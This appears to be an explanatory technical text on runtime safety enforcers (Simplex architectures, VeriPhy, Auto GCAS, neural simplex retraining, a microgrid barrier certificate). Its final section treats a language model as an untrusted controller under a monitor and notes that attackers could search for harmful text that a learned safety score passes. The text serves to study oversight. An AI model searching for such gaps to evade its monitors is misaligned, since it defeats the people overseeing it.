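A system described as verified may have proofs for only some of these layers. For the mixed-trust system, de Niz and colleagues cite a formal proof of uberXMHF's memory isolation, but they assume that the logical enforcer and the code that discards late commands are correct. They added the hypervisor's scheduler as a verifiable component, which does not mean its proof is finished. The hypervisor also does not stop a trusted task that exceeds its stated running time, so understating one task's running time could make other trusted tasks late.

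#### From the model to machine code

Even if every layer has a proof, the proofs may not fit together. For example, a proof about the safe region uses exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) connects the layers with a chain of proofs. The engineer first proves a model of the plant and controller safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. VeriPhy then derives an enforcer from this proof and compiles it with CakeML, a compiler proven correct.

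VeriPhy handles rounding by storing each number as an interval that contains the true value. Suppose the vehicle is 4.1 metres from the wall and its speed is between 4.0 and 4.1 m/s. Its stopping distance is then between 4 and about 4.2 metres, so the computer can't determine whether the vehicle can stop in time. In such cases the enforcer uses the fallback command.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. The enforcer ran at least every 220 milliseconds. The robot could travel 5.5 centimetres in that time, so the enforcer let it keep driving only if the obstacle was at least that far away. When a faulty controller drove the robot at full speed towards an obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

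The chain still relies on unproven components, including the sensor and actuator drivers and the memory isolation between the untrusted controller and the enforcer. A verified hypervisor could provide that isolation. The proof also allows the program to stop if it runs out of memory, and the enforcer can detect a late control cycle but not prevent one. A machine that uses VeriPhy therefore still needs a temporal enforcer.

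*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that extends the method to more kinds of models. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a monitor derived from a KeYmaera X proof on a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. Most of the proof is complete before the car drives, so the monitor only has to evaluate an arithmetic formula. The network may violate this formula temporarily if a separate calculation finds no collision in the near future, but during those periods the car lacks the formula's long-term guarantee.

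### Trust in the sensors

False sensor readings can defeat an enforcer even if it is correct, protected and runs on time. In the minidrone experiment, the drone's position came from six motion-capture cameras through a desktop computer and a network, and the fence depended on all of them. In the example program for mixed-trust computing, the untrusted part reads the state and passes it to the logical enforcer. A system that must withstand a hostile controller therefore needs a protected route for sensor readings as well as for commands.

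One defence is to compare successive readings with the plant's equations. If the vehicle is moving at 4 m/s and can change its speed by at most 2 m/s², its distance from the wall must fall by between 0.39 and 0.41 metres in a tenth of a second. After allowing for normal sensor noise, any other change means the sensor or the model is wrong. VeriPhy generates a check of this kind automatically. If the check fails, the machine can still try its fallback, but Bohrer and colleagues' safety guarantee no longer applies. The check also misses errors small enough to be consistent with the model.

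Another defence is a second, independent sensor. De Niz (2022), in *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, gives the example of a vehicle that brakes at 10 m/s² and has LIDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and sonar, which uses sound. The LIDAR detects obstacles up to 20 metres away and the sonar up to 5. The vehicle may drive at up to 20 m/s with LIDAR but only up to 10 m/s with sonar, because it must be able to stop within the sensor's range.

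If the LIDAR fails at full speed, the vehicle brakes to 10 m/s before it switches to an enforcer that uses the sonar. Braking takes 15 of the 20 metres that the LIDAR last showed to be clear, and the sonar covers the remaining 5. This leaves no time to detect the failure. A delay of a tenth of a second would use another 2 metres, so a real vehicle would need a lower speed limit and a way to detect the failure, such as comparing the two sensors' readings when an obstacle is within range of both.

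## Tests on aircraft, drones and learned controllers

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service since 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, and the aircraft is in the allowed set as long as it has not hit the ground. Auto GCAS relies on a predicted recovery manoeuvre rather than a Lyapunov function. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map to determine whether a collision is imminent. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

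This makes it similar to the predictive enforcers, with one fixed manoeuvre as the stored plan. A safe set computed in advance would have to account for every hill and valley on the route. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* explains that if the safe set is hard to define but a backup manoeuvre is known, the enforcer can use the manoeuvre instead.

### Auto GCAS in service

The student pilot's recovery in May 2016 shows why the system acts instead of only sounding an alarm. He was unconscious and could not respond to the cockpit's audio warnings, which were "altitude" just before he fell through 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. At the rate the aircraft was falling, it would have covered the last 3,000 feet in about three seconds. According to Lockheed Martin, the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself, so the recovery was not entirely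 automatic.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, but both are higher than an earlier AFRL count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, in which the latest save was in July 2020.

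AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, the cause of three quarters of F-16 fatalities. The number of saves alone cannot confirm that rate, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in 103 test flights, completed in 2010. If the pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below 0.18 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is far from proof that the aircraft can never hit the ground, and the pilot can override the system. But the case for Auto GCAS is very strong when compared with flying an F-16 without it, which is the sensible comparison.

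### Neural networks flying in groups

By contrast, the evidence for enforcers on neural controllers is mostly a proof about a model followed by simulation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance* (2025) applies the design by Mehmood and colleagues, which always keeps a checked plan in reserve, to two cases. In one, neural networks steer a group of simulated F-16s. The networks occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the enforcer provably prevents collisions. In the other, several robots coordinate their movements using model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead.

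The paper also describes a safe way to blend the commands of the untrusted and backup controllers when many machines move together. Blending them this way reduces the loss of performance when the enforcer intervenes. Jäger and colleagues' objection that two commands can cancel each other out applies to unchecked blends. The no-collision result holds for the equations of the simulated aircraft, and flying the real aircraft in a group would also test those equations.

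### Retraining a network after an override

Each override records a mistake that engineers can use to improve the network. In early Simplex designs, when a controller issued an unrecoverable command, the enforcer disabled the controller until someone re-enabled it by hand. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues instead retrain the network while the backup controller is in charge. The network continues to compute commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A program simulates each command's effect over one control period and heavily penalizes any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region.

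Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover has 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that deliver 1.6 m/s². Its safe set is the vehicle's stopping condition with a margin. One period after the command, the nearest obstacle must be at least

0.21 + v²/3.2

metres away. The second term is the stopping distance. The first consists of a 20-centimetre clearance and one centimetre for any part of an obstacle that sticks out between two sensors' lines of sight. At top speed the enforcer therefore takes over at 0.41 metres. It hands control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching.

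In 10,000 runs from random starting positions, the enforcer overrode the network in 456. The backup controller brakes, picks a clear heading at random and drives on. It was in control for an average of about 16 seconds in these runs. To measure the effect of retraining, Phan and colleagues then ran the network without the enforcer from 1,000 starting positions.

| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
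|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

After 20,000 updates the network made fewer unrecoverable mistakes, but more runs timed out and its average score was slightly worse than at the start. By the end, the timeouts and the score had both improved on their starting levels. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, probably because retraining concentrates on situations that the rover meets. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table does not show how the network would do in a new field. The retrained network still made an unrecoverable mistake in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needs its enforcer.

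#### An artificial pancreas

The second example is a simulated insulin pump for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Too much insulin is especially dangerous because the pump cannot take insulin back, so the backup controller turns the pump off. A state counts as recoverable if glucose will not fall below 4 with the pump off. The enforcer therefore protects the patient only from low blood sugar, and nothing stops glucose from rising above 11 while the pump is off.

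Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained network, to imitate the mismatch that may arise when a controller trained on a standard patient model is used on a particular patient. The enforcer overrode the network in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. Without the enforcer, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network in none. The poor starting point accounts for much of the difference, but the result is still useful because such mismatches may occur in practice.

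#### Why silent corrections make poor training

How a training scheme scores unsafe commands matters a great deal. Many schemes use an enforcer to replace the network's unsafe commands, then train the network on the replacements. Phan and colleagues compared this with penalising the network's own command, using a simulated pendulum and two standard learning algorithms, with a million training steps for each.

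They then tested each network from 1,000 starting states with no backup to correct it. The networks trained on the backup controller's replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. Networks trained on random safe replacements did no better. The networks trained with the penalty never issued an unrecoverable command. The first group probably failed because its training data contained only safe commands, so those networks never received a low score for an unsafe one.

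If the enforcer has been balancing the pendulum during training, an engineer who sees no accidents could easily conclude that the network has learned to do it. Counting the enforcer's overrides would reveal the mistake.

### A microgrid under attack

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested an enforcer whose safe set comes from a Lyapunov function. They tested it on a microgrid, a small power network with its own sources, in this case solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network regulates the solar panels' voltage, which must stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The backup uses droop control, a simple proportional method that is standard in power systems.

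The researchers used sum-of-squares programming to find a Lyapunov function for the backup controller. They started with one of its sublevel sets that lay within the voltage limits, then used the program to enlarge it into shapes that a sublevel set could not have. This produced a barrier certificate, a polynomial h that is positive in the safe region and has 41, 67 or 92 terms, depending on which sources are connected.

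The enforcer checks a command every 3.2 milliseconds. It uses a Taylor series to estimate h at the end of the period from the current values of h and its derivatives, then subtracts a bound on the error. If the result is zero or less, the backup takes over. This method avoids computing a reachable set, which would be slow.

Suppose the approaching vehicle is 8.5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, and the untrusted controller commands full acceleration for half a second. The function h = d − v²/4 is 4.5 and is falling at 8 per second, so a first-order estimate of h after the half second is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. The error in this estimate is at most 0.5, which leaves no margin, so the enforcer switches. The exact test also gives 8.5 metres as the limit for full acceleration.

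The published proof has a gap because it treats the estimate for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period. But h could fall below zero and recover before the next check, as when the vehicle touches the wall and backs away. Under a second condition, the backup takes over if any state variable could reach its stated limits within the period. This closes the gap as long as every state within those limits is safe.

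#### Performance with and without the enforcer

In 100 ordinary runs for each of three configurations, the enforcer never intervened. The network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the droop controller, so the microgrid would reach its target voltage more slowly if the backup ran it all the time.

Damare and colleagues tested whether the enforcer acts too early by replacing the network with a controller that only raises the voltage. Over 100 runs, the enforcer switched to the backup at an average of 492.1 volts, against a limit of 494.4 volts. This was about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. The backup needs some of that time to reverse the rise, so the enforcer switched only slightly earlier than necessary.

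The attack used the network's gradients to search for states, close to ordinary ones, in which the network issues a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states in each of three configurations, it found 8, 6 and 5 such states. The network alone broke the voltage limit from all 19, but with the enforcer it broke the limit from none of them. States this rare would be very hard to find by random testing, but an attacker who knows the network can search for them directly.

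After an override, the backup kept control for 7 to 19 periods on average, depending on how cautious the rule for handing back control was. Retraining the network during these intervals eliminated all the failures under the two more cautious settings but left some under the least cautious one. However, Damare and colleagues tested the retrained networks on the same states that had triggered the retraining. They did not run the attack again, so it might have found other weak points in the new networks.

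All of these tests ran on a detailed real-time simulator of power systems, whereas the proof covers a simpler set of equations with no disturbances. In the configuration used for the timing test, the voltages in the two models differed by at most 0.08 per cent. This difference was small compared with the enforcer's margin, which was 0.46 per cent below the limit, but the proof does not account for it. In some runs the researchers disconnected the generator or the battery, and the network kept the voltage steady. Those runs are evidence about the network but not about the certificate, which applies only to the configuration it was computed for.

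### Comparing intervention rates

The simulations give very different intervention rates.

| Case | Runs | Runs with an override | The untrusted controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 10,000 | 456 | Unrecoverable command in 100 of 1,000 runs |
| Artificial pancreas | 10,000 | 250, all in the first 400 | Unrecoverable state in 1,000 of 1,000 runs |
| Microgrid, ordinary states | 300 | 0 | No override needed |
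| Microgrid, attacked states | 19 | 19 | Voltage limit broken in all 19 |

The last column describes each network before retraining. An unrecoverable command is one after which the backup controller can no longer guarantee safety. A collision may not follow, so the rover's 100 runs would not all have ended in a crash.

These rates can't be used to rank the enforcers, because a high rate may mean that the enforcer is too cautious or that the controller is bad. For the pancreas, the cause was clearly the controller. The microgrid test with the rising voltage separates the two causes. Its controller is bad by design, so the test measures only how long the enforcer waits before intervening.

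 Anyone with a simulator could repeat it for another enforcer.

At top speed the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop and the enforcer requires 0.41, so about half of the distance in the formula is clearance that the designers chose. Auto GCAS is designed to wait until the last moment, because a fighter pilot would have little use for a system that kept interrupting low-level flying.

The share of time that the untrusted controller is in control is often more informative than the number of overrides. It was 87.5 per cent for gatekeeper in Kim and colleagues' hallway test, but at most about 9 per cent for Romagnoli and colleagues' drone autopilot with software rejuvenation. The second design assumes a much more capable opponent, and that assumption accounts for most of the time its untrusted controller loses.

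Physical tests can expose errors in the designer's equations that simulations miss, as Brunke and colleagues found when they flew a 30-gram drone. But that drone moved only up and down, and the wheeled robot that Bohrer and colleagues used never exceeded 25 centimetres per second. Both tests were far from the conditions in which Auto GCAS has worked.

### Language models as planners and text generators

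A language model can serve as a robot's untrusted controller, for example by choosing the next place to go while ordinary software turns that choice into motor commands. The state is still the robot's position and speed, the dynamics model is still its equations of motion, and the safe set can be the same stopping condition as before. The whole guarantee still holds because the proof doesn't depend on where the commands come from.

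The enforcer must run at its own rate, though, because a vehicle moving at 4 m/s travels 8 metres in the two seconds a language model might take to answer. A reference governor suits this arrangement, since the language model then only requests set points. If the language model can also write and run programs on the robot's computer, the enforcer must be isolated from them as it would be from any other hostile software.

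The guarantee covers only what the state describes. To stop a robot from handing a child a bottle of bleach, the designer would have to include the bottle's contents and the person's age in the state, and the robot would have to sense both reliably.

Text generation can be written as a control problem too. The state x is the text so far, and the input u is the next token, a word or part of a word. The equation of motion is

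next x = x followed by u.

This model is exact, which no model of a drone is. The set of permitted inputs is the vocabulary, and the obvious backup law is to stop writing. Suppose that a function h is non-negative exactly on the acceptable texts. An enforcer could then apply Wabersich and colleagues' condition to each candidate token:

h(next x) ≥ (1 − s)h(x).

If the text so far scores 0.4 and s = 0.5, the score after the next token must be at least 0.2. Stopping leaves the text unchanged, so a safe action always exists, provided that an unfinished text is acceptable whenever its score is acceptable. Under these assumptions, the induction proof is the same as for the vehicle. A Lyapunov function is less natural here, because a text's only equilibrium is its end.

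The function h is hard to define for text. For the vehicle, it follows from the braking distance, but no equation defines a harmful text, so in practice h would have to be another learned model. The proof would then guarantee only that this model's score stays non-negative, not that the text is harmless. An attacker could search for harmful texts that score well, much as the attack on the microgrid searched for states in which the network failed.

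The guarantee is weaker still in conversations, because the user's next message changes the state and acts as a disturbance with no useful bound. The language model can refuse to answer as a backup, but harm can also come from combining several answers that are each acceptable, perhaps from separate conversations, so the state would have to include all of them. If the model can send emails or change files, the state also has to include the accounts and computers it acts on, and no equation describes their behaviour exactly. The enforcer can still block particular actions, such as deleting a file, but showing that the whole system stays safe would require a model of everything those actions affect.
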